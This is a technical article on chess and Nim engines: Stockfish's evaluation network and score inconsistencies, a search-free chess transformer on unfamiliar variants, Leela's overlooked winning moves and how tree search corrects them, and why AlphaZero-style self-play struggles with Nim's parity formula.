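The small network that replaced Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation is an *efficiently updatable neural network* (NNUE), a design the programmer Yu Nasu introduced for shogi in 2018. Stockfish adopted it in version 12, in 2020. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network is small enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate every position in an alpha-beta search, whereas Leela's much larger network runs on a graphics processor.

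Most of the network's weights are in its first layer, whose inputs are the pieces and their squares. A move changes only a few of these inputs. When a pawn moves from e2 to e4, the program subtracts the weights for a pawn on e2 and adds those for a pawn on e4. It then recalculates only the small layers that follow. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of a processor benchmark based on Stockfish, states that most of the arithmetic uses low-precision fixed-point numbers, which a computer handles as integers.

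The developers have had difficulty with lopsided positions. The version that SPEC describes used the network only when the game was close, and switched to the handcrafted evaluation when one side was far ahead. When the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in version 16.1, they added a second, smaller network for lopsided positions. They dropped that network in version 19, and report that this made Stockfish stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed.

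Fischer random chess, or Chess960, can be used to test Stockfish on unfamiliar positions with ordinary material. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports Stockfish 17.1's evaluations of the game's 960 starting positions. At depth 10, the highest score was +5.89 for White, which would mean an almost certain win before either side had moved. The highest score fell to about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30. None of the three highest-scoring positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. Averages over all the starting positions were much more stable. A shallow score in an unfamiliar position can therefore be badly wrong, though the test doesn't separate the network's errors from those of the pruned search.

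Scores for common openings appear more stable, though they still change. In the preprint *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) used Stockfish 18 to select 1,661 popular opening positions with scores within 0.1 of zero at depth 28. Extending the search to depth 36 moved 267 of the scores outside that range, although a change of a few hundredths could be enough to do so. Leela also scored 1,660 of the positions as roughly equal, but that agreement is weaker evidence because Stockfish's developers use Leela's scores to train their network.

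Stockfish can't handle some inputs at all. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that it can't play Horde, a variant in which White has no king. When Martin and colleagues gave versions 15 and 16 illegal positions, the program either crashed or returned a score anyway. Version 19 checks positions more strictly and stops with an error message if it finds a fault.

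### Equivalent positions with different scores

Nobody knows the correct score for most chess positions, so testers can't mark Stockfish's scores right or wrong. A *metamorphic test* instead compares the scores of positions that should have the same value. For example, if a tester turns the board around and swaps the colours, White's advantage should become an equal advantage for Black.

Méndez and colleagues ran such tests on Stockfish 15 in 2023 and found many failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives the size of their dataset as more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues repeated the study, counting two scores x and y (after correcting for the change of colours) as inconsistent only if both of these conditions held:

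|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ

The second condition matters because a difference of one pawn changes little when a side is already ten pawns ahead. At depth 10, the colour-swap test failed for 31% of positions with strict thresholds (ε = 0.1 pawns, δ = 0.05) and for 10% with looser ones (ε = 1 pawn, δ = 0.5).

Many of those positions were randomly generated, and a search of ten half-moves is very shallow by modern standards. Searching to depth 20 raised the colour-swap failure rate on the original dataset by about seven percentage points on average, but it helped on positions from real games. On 21,000 positions from Lichess, Stockfish at depth 20 failed a similar test, which flips the board from left to right, 3.4% of the time on average, and almost never when ε was above 0.3 pawns.

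Positions from real games can still produce large discrepancies at particular search depths. Stockfish 15 scored one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen at +0.66 at depth 20. The colour-swapped version should have scored −0.66, but it scored −2.17. The two scores agreed closely at depth 19, and again from depth 25 to depth 30. For all 200 realistic positions they sampled, Martin and colleagues found a depth beyond which the inconsistencies stopped, given up to 15 minutes of search.

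Most of the failures at depth 10 came from the order in which Stockfish lists legal moves. Flipping the board changes that order, and the order affects which moves the program skips or searches less deeply. Modifying the program to use matching orders removed 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% of those in Lichess positions. At depth 20, the same change completely removed only 10% of the differences in random positions and 5% of those in Lichess positions, although it reduced about half to less than 0.4 pawns.

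Martin and colleagues conclude that this behaviour is "not a bug, but a feature" of how chess programs explore positions. This is a reasonable judgement about the code, because the search is working as intended, but it doesn't help someone who relies on the scores, since at least one of two inconsistent scores must be wrong. The largest differences at depth 20 arose when Stockfish found a forced mate in one of the two positions but missed the equivalent mate in the other. This happened in more than 3% of random positions, compared with 0.4% of Lichess positions.

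Programs that don't use alpha-beta search can also be inconsistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested both Leela and Stockfish, letting Stockfish search about 81,000 positions per move so that the two were equally strong. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that both programs failed all four kinds of check.

### Which settings give the same move twice

Stockfish gives the same answer each time it searches the same position if it runs on a single thread (one sequence of instructions), starts with empty memory and searches to a fixed depth or number of positions. It may still score equivalent positions differently.

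Stockfish's developers test whether its searches are reproducible. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20170109-0930* (2017) records a script that does this and another that compares the number of positions examined in a standard benchmark. Each version has its own number as a signature, and Next Chess Move lists 2,497,913 for Stockfish 19. If a code change alters the search, the number will usually change too.

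Stockfish's code adds what its comments call a random component to the scores of draws. This component is −1 or +1, in very small internal units, depending on how many positions the program has searched so far. A repeated single-threaded search reaches the same counts, so it gets the same values. When a user deliberately weakens the program, however, it sometimes chooses an inferior move at random.

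Other common settings make the result less predictable:

| Setting | Why the answer can change |
|---|---|
| Several threads | they share one transposition table, and small differences in timing change which stored scores each thread finds |
| A time limit | a faster or less busy processor searches more positions before time runs out |
| Memory kept from earlier searches | stored scores and move-ordering statistics change what the next search examines |

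A user in the forum discussion *stockfish different evaluation values* ran Stockfish 9 twice on the same position with two threads, clearing the hash table before the second run. At depth 28, the two runs produced different best moves, with scores of −0.52 and −0.50. In *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, another user found that Stockfish on a phone repeated its moves and scores when it used one thread, but not when it used two.

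The evidence favours multithreading over NNUE as the explanation for this variation. Stockfish 9, which predates NNUE, already varied with two threads. Martin and colleagues got identical results when they repeated their single-threaded experiments with Stockfish 15, which uses NNUE. Park's single-threaded rerun of Stockfish 18 exactly reproduced the earlier scores at every depth the two runs shared. Some people have blamed NNUE, including a user in the chess.com thread *Stockfish giving deterministic results* who expected version 14 to be less predictable because of its network, but who also pointed to multiple processor cores.

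The network needn't cause any variation, because it uses integer arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, which are rounded, the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. Thousands of small updates could give the same position slightly different scores, depending on the moves that led to it. Integer additions are exact as long as the numbers stay within range, so their order doesn't matter.

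Time limits have caused problems for researchers. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) gave Stockfish 15.1 ten milliseconds a move. The rates of wins and draws changed when they switched both the computer and the program that ran the games, and they couldn't tell which change was responsible. For later experiments, they limited Stockfish 19 to 3,000 positions a move instead.

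Their work also shows that controlling the search doesn't by itself make a claim based on engine games reproducible. They had weakened versions of Stockfish play 17,400 games to compare chess openings, and the best-scoring opening changed with the strength of the players. But when they simulated such studies with 290 games per opening and realistic differences between ten openings, the top scorer was actually the best opening only 44% of the time. The opening move d3 had looked weak in the original games, but new games didn't confirm this.

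## Chess networks without search and with it

Stockfish generates its moves from the rules of chess, so it plays legally even in positions where its scores are unreliable. A network that plays without search has to learn both the rules and the strategy from data. Mészáros and colleagues trained such a network and tested how well it applied both in types of positions they had excluded from its training data.

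### A transformer trained on Stockfish's moves

The network is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and has 270 million parameters. It takes a line of text describing the current position and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. It then plays the most probable move, even if that move is illegal.

The training data were about 528 million positions from games on Lichess. Each came with the best move according to Stockfish 16, which had spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move. Mészáros and colleagues first removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotion. In these, a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They tested the network on about 1,000 positions of each kind below and compared its moves with those of Stockfish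 17 at depth 20.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
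| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's moves were nearly always legal. On the puzzles of the removed types it made four illegal moves, each with a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. Even on the crowded boards, which held two kings, up to four white rooks and up to fifteen white knights, nine in ten of its moves were legal.

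Move quality is harder to judge, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position offers. A puzzle has one move that is much better than the rest, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets of puzzles. The network's move accuracy was less than three percentage points lower on the unfamiliar puzzles. It played the whole solution correctly in 58.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones. The much larger fall in game positions may partly reflect positions with several winning moves, which are common when a player has three queens. The same caution applies to the crowded boards, although a top-ten rate of 13.8% suggests that the network chose moves very poorly there.

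The top-ten rate for Chess960 starting positions, by contrast, overstates the network's performance. A player has at most 20 legal first moves, and Stockfish and the network usually choose from about 12 of them. If the top ten all came from those 12, a random pick among the 12 would be in the top ten 83% of the time. The network also varied its first move less than Stockfish did. It advanced either the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 positions (72%), while Stockfish's two most frequent moves accounted for 31%. The arrangement of the pieces apparently influenced the network's choice less than Stockfish's.

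### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also ran tournaments between the network and five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. Each pair of players met 100 times. In Chess960, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before the players took over.

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing everything White has. Ordinary Stockfish cannot represent Black's goal, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants.

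| Game | Network's score | Place out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 61% | third |
| Chess960 | 36% | fifth |
| Horde | 15% | last |

The Chess960 result is the clearest evidence that the shift weakened the network. The rules for moving the pieces and the goal were the same, yet the network performed worse than two versions of Stockfish that it had outperformed in standard chess. Those versions used search in both games.

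Horde also shows a limit of search. A program can search for ways to reach a new goal only after someone has written that goal into it, and the network has no explicit rule defining the goal that someone could rewrite.

The network won 31 of 250 games of Horde as White and 45 of 250 as Black, according to the table of results. (The text gives 76 for Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.) Mészáros and colleagues see the higher number of wins as Black as a sign that the network had adapted to the new goal. This is weak evidence, because capturing pieces is also a good idea in ordinary chess, and Black wins slightly more often than White in Horde anyway.

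On Lichess, where the network played both people and other programs, the Chess960 gap almost disappeared. The network was rated 1550 in standard chess at very fast time limits, ahead of 48.5% of players, and 1571 in Chess960, ahead of 42.9%. Its Horde rating was only 1178, ahead of 8.4%. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so a shuffled starting position weakens their play as much as the network's.

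That explanation is plausible, but the Lichess games can't confirm it because nobody controlled who the opponents were. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and the share who were people rose from 14% to 57%. Each rating is also based on only 100 games. The tournament is better evidence of the shift's effect because its set of opponents was fixed.

The Lichess games also showed that the network cannot tell when it is repeating a position, a weakness unrelated to whether the position is familiar. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input contains only the current board. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess, compared with 5% in the tournament, where Stockfish could detect repetitions and avoid them.

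### Correct moves that Leela's network discards

Leela's network normally guides a search, but its policy output can also choose moves without one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined a version with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next. To find out which move the network ranks highest after a given layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and read the policy output.

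Later layers generally improve the play. In a tournament run by Sandmann and colleagues, the full network reached a rating of 2268, while the version without its last layer reached 1670. In some puzzles, however, a middle layer ranks the winning move first and the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, 45.6% of which end in checkmate. They kept a puzzle only if the full network could continue the winning line once it was started, meaning that it gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%.

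The network still seems to calculate future moves in these positions, which counts against one possible explanation, that this calculation breaks down. Earlier research had found that Leela's network represents moves beyond the next one and uses them in its choice. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat weaker effects. In one experiment, they cut a single internal link that carries information from the target square of the solution's third move (the player's second) to the target square of the first move. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this changed the odds of the correct move more than cutting all 4,095 other links in the same group at once. A simple decoder could read the third move from the network's internal numbers with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved.

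The evidence points instead to a learned preference for safe moves. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure the preference layer by layer, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed the handcrafted scores for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8. They calculated the average change in each score that a layer's move probabilities would produce:

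preference = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability of move m and Δc(m) is the change it causes in the score. Suppose a quiet move raises the safety of the player's own king by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 30. A layer that gives them 30% and 70% has a preference of 6 − 21 = −15, and one that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of 14 − 9 = +5. Across real positions, the last few layers shifted in this direction. They put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

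To test whether the preference causes the mistakes or is only correlated with them, Sandmann and colleagues intervened on the network. They calculated which change to its internal numbers would increase its preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the numbers in the opposite direction just before the last layer. They chose the size of the shift using a different collection of puzzles. With a shift of that size, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not in the other collection. Shifts in random directions helped far less.

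On the other collection, 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 more puzzles with the push but failed 129 that it had previously solved. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. These last solutions can't be suppressed answers of the kind the experiment was designed to find, so part of the effect may be a general push towards checks, captures and sacrifices, which are often correct in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this possibility and found that a score's association with such moves predicted only part of its effect. They ran these interventions on a single network and do not know exactly how it implements the preference. A preference for safety explains many of the mistakes, but probably not all.

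### How much search corrects the mistakes

Leela solves nearly all the forgotten puzzles when its search is on. Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete program with its default settings and different limits on the number of visits. They counted a puzzle as solved if the program played the first move of the solution.

| Visit limit | Full network | Policy read before the last layer |
|---|---|---|
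| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With one visit, the program plays the policy network's first choice. The full network therefore scores zero, because a forgotten puzzle is by definition one where its first choice is wrong. AlphaZero's 2017 hardware could have made 2,048 visits in about a fortieth of a second, so the correction takes little time in practice.

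Removing the last layer would not be a good general remedy. On 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves without search, the policy read before the last layer solves only 76.7% with one visit, but 98.6% with eight visits.

Training would have taught the network the right move if these positions had come up. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the search typically stopped after about 860 visits, and on average 93.1% of them went to the winning move. They conclude that the positions most likely never occurred in training, and that the network applied a preference that works well in the positions it learned from.

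The training search favoured the wrong move in 49 puzzles, although Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all of them. In most of these, Leela's value network scored the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. Search can correct a poor policy more easily when the value network is right, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles the value network gave the player a better chance after the winning move than after the one the policy network chose.

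### The formula that divides the visits

At each position on its path through the tree, Monte Carlo tree search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value of the positions examined after the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and n is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all moves from the position, and c controls how strongly the search explores. A move with few visits gets a bonus that grows as the search visits other moves, but the bonus is proportional to P.

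In the forgotten puzzles, the full network still gives the solution a median probability of 15.9%. The exploration bonus for such a move soon becomes large enough for the search to try it, and the value network then usually rates it highly. The search can take far longer to try a winning move with a much lower probability.

Suppose a position has only two moves and c is 1.5. The policy network gives the favoured move a probability of 0.999, and every visit to it returns an average value of 0.3. The other move has a probability of 0.001 and no visits, and the search treats its unknown value as 0. After N visits to the favoured move, the formula gives

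favoured move: 0.3 + 1.4985 · √N / (1 + N)

other move: 0.0015 · √N

| Visits so far | Favoured move | Other move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4484 | 0.0150 |
| 10,000 | 0.3150 | 0.1500 |
| 40,000 | 0.3075 | 0.3000 |
| 42,000 | 0.3073 | 0.3074 |

The search first tries the other move after about 42,000 visits, even if that move wins by force. If the first visit also returns 0 because the win only becomes visible several moves later, the second comes after about 164,000 visits. The wait depends heavily on the probability the policy network gives the move. At 0.01 the first visit would come after about 580 visits, and at 0.1 after 17.

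The count refers to visits to the position where the choice arises. If that position is deeper in the tree and only one visit in ten reaches it, the search needs 420,000 visits from the current position to make 42,000 there.

Leela's actual search differs from this simplified version in several ways. Its constant c grows slowly with the number of visits, and an unvisited move starts with a value somewhat below the average found so far. With the default reduction of 0.33, that starting value would be about −0.03 in the example, close to the 0 assumed there.

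A more important difference is that Leela now flattens the policy probabilities before it searches. With the default setting in the version that Sandmann and colleagues used, the probability of 0.001 would rise to about 0.006, and the first visit in the example would come after about 1,350 visits instead of 42,000. Moves with very low policy probabilities would still be at a disadvantage in the search.

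### Forced mates that a long search missed

Zhou and Riis describe a mate in five that Leela missed after more than a million visits. The policy network gave the winning rook move 16.5%, compared with 35.9% for the move it ranked highest, and the value network scored the two moves almost equally, so by the formula the search would have tried the winning move within its first few visits. The difficulty must have come later in the line, where the policy network may have given a necessary move very little probability or the value network may have scored the positions wrongly.

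*Chess AI* (2021) reports a similar failure in more detail. Leela searched 60 million positions in a chess puzzle without finding the forced mate. Its policy network assigned a probability of 15.8% to a capture and 7.4% to the winning check, and the search then devoted 92.5% of its visits to the capture. The check still received 7.4% of the visits, or more than four million, so the search did examine the right first move. But the winning line includes a bishop sacrifice on the third move, by a side already behind in material. Leela evaluated every position before the mate as bad, so the average value did not lead the search to continue down the line.

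Both failures involve versions of Leela from around 2021. Zhou and Riis used an older network design than the transformer Sandmann and colleagues tested, so a current version may well find these mates. But the high solve rates in the later study don't rule out similar failures, because it included only puzzles that some layer of the network had solved and in which the network gave a high probability to the rest of the line. This excludes puzzles in which a later move has a tiny probability, where the formula predicts the longest waits.

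### Checking Leela's scores in other positions

Puzzles test Leela on positions with a single winning move, which most positions don't have. For endgames with few pieces, tablebases give the exact result with perfect play, and Haque, Wei and Müller used them to look for errors in Leela's play. With more pieces, testers can still check whether Leela's scores are consistent with each other, as in the tests of equivalent positions on Stockfish.

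Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela's consistency in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Leela searched each position with 400 visits, and its settings made its answers repeatable, so random variation could not explain any difference between them. Three of the four checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games.

| Check | What should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Forced move | the score before and after a player makes the only legal move |
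| Recommended move | the score before and after Leela's own preferred move |
| Mirrored position | the score after exchanging the two sides |
| Rotated or reflected board | the score after turning or flipping a board without pawns |

The last check needs positions without pawns because pawns move in only one direction. Such positions are rare in master games, so Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr generated 200,000 of them, giving both players a king and the same four other pieces. They compared each position's score with the scores of its seven rotations and reflections.

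Like Stockfish, Leela failed all four kinds of check. Move order explained most of Stockfish's inconsistencies in shallow searches, but Leela has another possible source of error. A reflected board is a different input to its network, and its training doesn't force the outputs for the original and reflected boards to match. The failures don't prove that Leela would choose a worse move, because two inconsistent scores can still lead to the same choice, and 400 visits are far fewer than Leela makes in a serious game.

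### What changes when the search is removed

Leela's network learned to support a search, so running it without search creates a distribution shift even if the rules, opponents and starting position stay the same. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) separates this shift into two mismatches.

First, the network was trained to predict the share of search visits each move received, which is useful for guiding another search but only a rough guide to the best move without one. If the network gives a safe move 45% and a winning sacrifice 40%, a search will examine both and can switch to the sacrifice, but without search the program will always play the safe move.

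The second mismatch is in the positions, because Leela's training games came from self-play with search. A network playing without search makes different and more frequent mistakes, which lead to positions that are less common in its training data. This kind of mismatch seems to explain the forgotten puzzles better, since the training search would usually have given the winning move most of its visits.

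Miłosz and colleagues tested a larger Leela network without search on forced mates from Lichess. Every move the network chose had to preserve the mate.

| Length of the mate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, which explains part of the decline. But the average success rate per move also falls, from about 97% in mates in three to 90% in mates in five. In a separate set of 100,000 general puzzles, the network's second choice was correct in 71% of the positions where its first choice was wrong. A search would probably have tried many of those moves early.

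Miłosz and colleagues then tried to remove the mismatch with further self-play, this time without any search. The network learned from the results of its own choices in positions that it reached by itself. Without any restraint, it soon put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four opening half-moves. To prevent this, they added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising:

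Σ P₀(a) · log(P₀(a) / P(a)),

where P₀ is the original probability of move a, P is the new one, and the sum covers all legal moves. If the original network gave two moves 60% and 40%, changing this to 70% and 30% costs only 0.02, but changing it to 99% and 1% costs 1.18.

Retraining produced small gains. The best retrained version was about 17 Elo points (±8) stronger than the original network, and Miłosz and colleagues caution that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. With the penalty, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The training ran for only 2,000 steps, so these results don't show what longer training could achieve.

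Retraining had a limitation similar to the search's. In general puzzles, it corrected about 41% of the original network's wrong choices when that network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none when the probability was below 5%. The network can learn that a move is good only after playing it in self-play, and it rarely plays moves with a very low probability.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest improvement in the study, but its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Training on puzzles had created another mismatch between training and play, because most positions in a game have no winning combination to find.

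## Nim: self-play on a game with a known formula

Unlike chess, Nim has a known formula that gives every winning move in every position. Zhou and Riis used the formula to measure how close an AlphaZero-style program comes to expert mastery.

### The nim-sum

In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the formula in 1901. It uses the *nim-sum*, which is calculated by writing each heap's size in binary and counting the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 wherever that count is odd and a 0 wherever it is even.

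| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the nim-sum is 9, or 1001 in binary. Whenever the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here that means flipping one heap's binary digits in the eights and ones columns. Flipping them in the heap of nine removes all nine counters. Every other heap would have to grow (the heap of seven would become 14), so taking the whole heap of nine is the only winning move.

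The formula works because a player who faces a nim-sum of zero must change exactly one heap. That changes at least one column from even to odd, so the opponent faces a nonzero nim-sum and can restore zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

### Why part of a position says nothing

Each digit of the nim-sum is a *parity*, meaning it depends only on whether a count is odd or even. Suppose every heap can hold from 0 to 7 counters, with all numbers equally likely, and someone covers one heap. The visible heaps have a nim-sum s between 0 and 7. The player to move is losing only if the hidden heap contains s counters, which has probability one in eight. That probability is the same for every s, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning.

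In chess or Go, the visible part of a partly covered board usually gives some information about who is winning. For example, a chess player who is a queen ahead on the visible squares is probably winning.

The result for Nim is exact only if the hidden heap's size can equal every possible value of s. For example, if someone covers the heap of one beside heaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9, the visible nim-sum is 8, so the player to move wins whether or not the hidden counter is still there.

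Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because there are no partial patterns to start from. A chess network can first learn that extra material helps and refine this later. In parity, changing a single digit reverses the answer, and a rule that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing. Engineers can set a network's weights by hand to compute parity, but training rarely finds such weights when the input is long.

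### The experiments with five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis first circulated their study in 2022, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026). They wrote their own AlphaZero-style program and trained it separately on three boards. The five-heap board started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13.

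The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. It was chosen because such networks can in theory compute parity. It had one shared layer of 128 units, followed by a policy output and a value output. The input was a row of numbers, with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each one removed and a −1 between heaps. Training on five heaps ran for 500 iterations, apparently with 100 games of self-play in each.

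| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Value accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% | well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | lower |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | near 50% | close to random |

A simulation is one round of Monte Carlo tree search. Value accuracy is the share of positions in which the network correctly predicts whether the player to move can win. Policy accuracy is the share in which its first choice is a winning move.

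The program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six. On seven heaps, it levelled off after about 420 iterations. The networks also fitted their training targets better over time on all three boards. A researcher looking only at these two measures could have missed how little the seven-heap network had learned.

The value accuracies are hard to interpret because the player to move wins in most Nim positions. By the formula, 90% of the five-heap positions are wins, so a network that always predicted a win would score 90% on the full set that Zhou and Riis used. On a random sample of seven-heap positions, it would score about 94%, far more than the trained network. Zhou and Riis don't report whether their samples for six and seven heaps contained equal numbers of wins and losses. The policy results are better evidence of what the network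 learned, since no single move wins in every position.

### Positions that search did not repair

On the five-heap starting position, the policy network assigned a probability of 97.9% to the winning move. After a small change to the position, leaving heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it assigned 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, although the only winning move is to take seven from that heap.

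The value network correctly evaluated taking eight as a losing move, but the search didn't find the winning move. Based on the percentages Zhou and Riis report, the winning move received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in more than four million. Since the search tried this move early and then rarely returned to it, the value network probably also misevaluated the resulting position.

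Search corrected one mistake on the six-heap board. The four moves the policy network rated highest were all losing moves, but it gave the top one a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move received 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

On the seven-heap starting position, the policy network gave all the moves similar probabilities, and the value network scored the resulting positions near zero. The formula gives three winning moves: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. After more than four million simulations, the winning move on the heap of 11 had 1.15% of the visits and the one on the heap of 13 had 0.65%. For the heap of nine, Zhou and Riis list taking seven, which loses, instead of taking three, so their figures don't show how many visits the winning move received.

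Exhaustive search would have easily solved all of these positions. The five-heap game has 3,840 positions, about a thousandth of the number of simulations. Even for seven heaps, retrograde analysis can label all 645,120 positions in one pass, because every move reduces the number of counters. No position has more than 49 legal moves, so the program would check fewer than 32 million moves. At one bit per position, the table would take about 81 kilobytes.

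### How weak play produces wrong labels

Self-play labels a position by who eventually won the game. In Nim, a player who misses a winning move gives the opponent a winning position, and the opponent may then make the same mistake. The label is therefore correct only if the number of mistakes made after that position is even.

If players in winning positions make a mistake 20% of the time and five such decisions remain in the game, the label will be correct only 54% of the time. With a 5% mistake rate, it would be correct about 80% of the time.

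Wrong labels occur in chess too, but a network can still learn that an extra queen helps, because players with one win more often even when both sides play badly. Parity has no comparable partial pattern for a network to learn. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier study, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), in which a modest share of wrong labels left a network guessing the parity of moderately long inputs.

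A value network trained on nearly random labels gives the search poor scores, so the search's visit counts are poor targets for the policy network. The program therefore keeps playing badly, and its next games produce more wrong labels. AlphaZero's training depends on each improvement making the next labels better, and this barely happened with seven heaps.

### Separating the training method from the network

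Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board to find out whether the method or the network was responsible.

In the first, they replaced the network with two lookup tables, one for the policy and one for the value, and kept the other settings the same. After 500 iterations, both tables were correct for about 80% of the positions. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network, which suggests that self-play had produced usable information that the network failed to learn. The value table, however, did no better than the value network.

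A lookup table also can't learn the value of a position until that position comes up in training. Covering 3,840 positions was feasible, but the experiment doesn't show how a table would do on seven heaps, where the network failed most clearly.

The second experiment used the same network on a changed game, in which one player could remove counters only from the first, third and fifth heaps, and the other only from the second and fourth. A player with no counters left to remove lost, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. Within ten iterations, the network gave its highest probability to taking a single counter.

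This shows that the program worked and that the network could process its input well enough for a simple strategy. But besides removing parity, the new game gave the policy network little need to use information about the position, because taking one counter is always a best move. A game that required detailed calculation but not parity would have been a better comparison.

### Whether a different system would do better

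Limited search may explain part of the failure. On seven heaps, 100 simulations spread over 49 legal moves come to about two per move, so a search guided by an uninformative policy network explores little beyond the immediate replies. The four-million-simulation searches don't show whether it does, because they used a network already trained with the smaller limit.

The input encoding may also have made the task harder. The network had to add up the counters in each heap and then, in effect, convert the totals to binary. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that their encoding makes the order of the heaps matter when it shouldn't, and that they didn't test other designs, such as transformers. They say they wanted to diagnose the difficulty rather than prove that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim.

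The 2026 revision of *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) describes a test in a more favourable setting. Riis gave a network 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, already written in binary, and trained it on correct winning moves instead of the results of self-play. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. He generated a million examples and used 80% for training.

A network given only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, close to chance. Neither correct labels nor binary input was enough, at least for a network of this size. However, 20 such heaps have about 10²⁴ possible positions, so the network had to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. With seven heaps, it could have trained on every position.

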